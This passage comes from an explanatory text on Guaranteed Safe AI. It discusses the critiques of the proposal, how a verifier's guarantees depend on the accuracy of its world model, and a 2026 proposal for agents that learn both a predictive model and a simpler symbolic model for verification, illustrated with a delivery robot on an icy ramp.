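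*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive published critiques. The proposal contains a partial answer, since a model that overapproximates the possible outcomes does not have to be accurate. For example, an engineer who does not know how slippery the ramp is can still measure the braking distance on ice and use it for every surface. This works when the engineer knows which conditions to include, and it rules out some useful routes for the robot.

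Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully to learned world models. A verifier can rule out every plan that is unsafe in the model, which stops the planner from exploiting gaps in the search for unsafe plans, but the verifier cannot supply the $\varepsilon$ that connects the model to reality. If the specification is a learned classifier, the verifier can prove that a plan satisfies the classifier, but not that the classifier detects when a wheel is over the edge.

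*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic model for verification, and keep correcting both as they act. It cites earlier work on learning world models whose simplification error can be measured. In conditions the agent has experienced, such measurements could replace some of the assumptions about $\varepsilon$. The delivery robot would need enough safe experience on ice for this, for example from tethered crossings.
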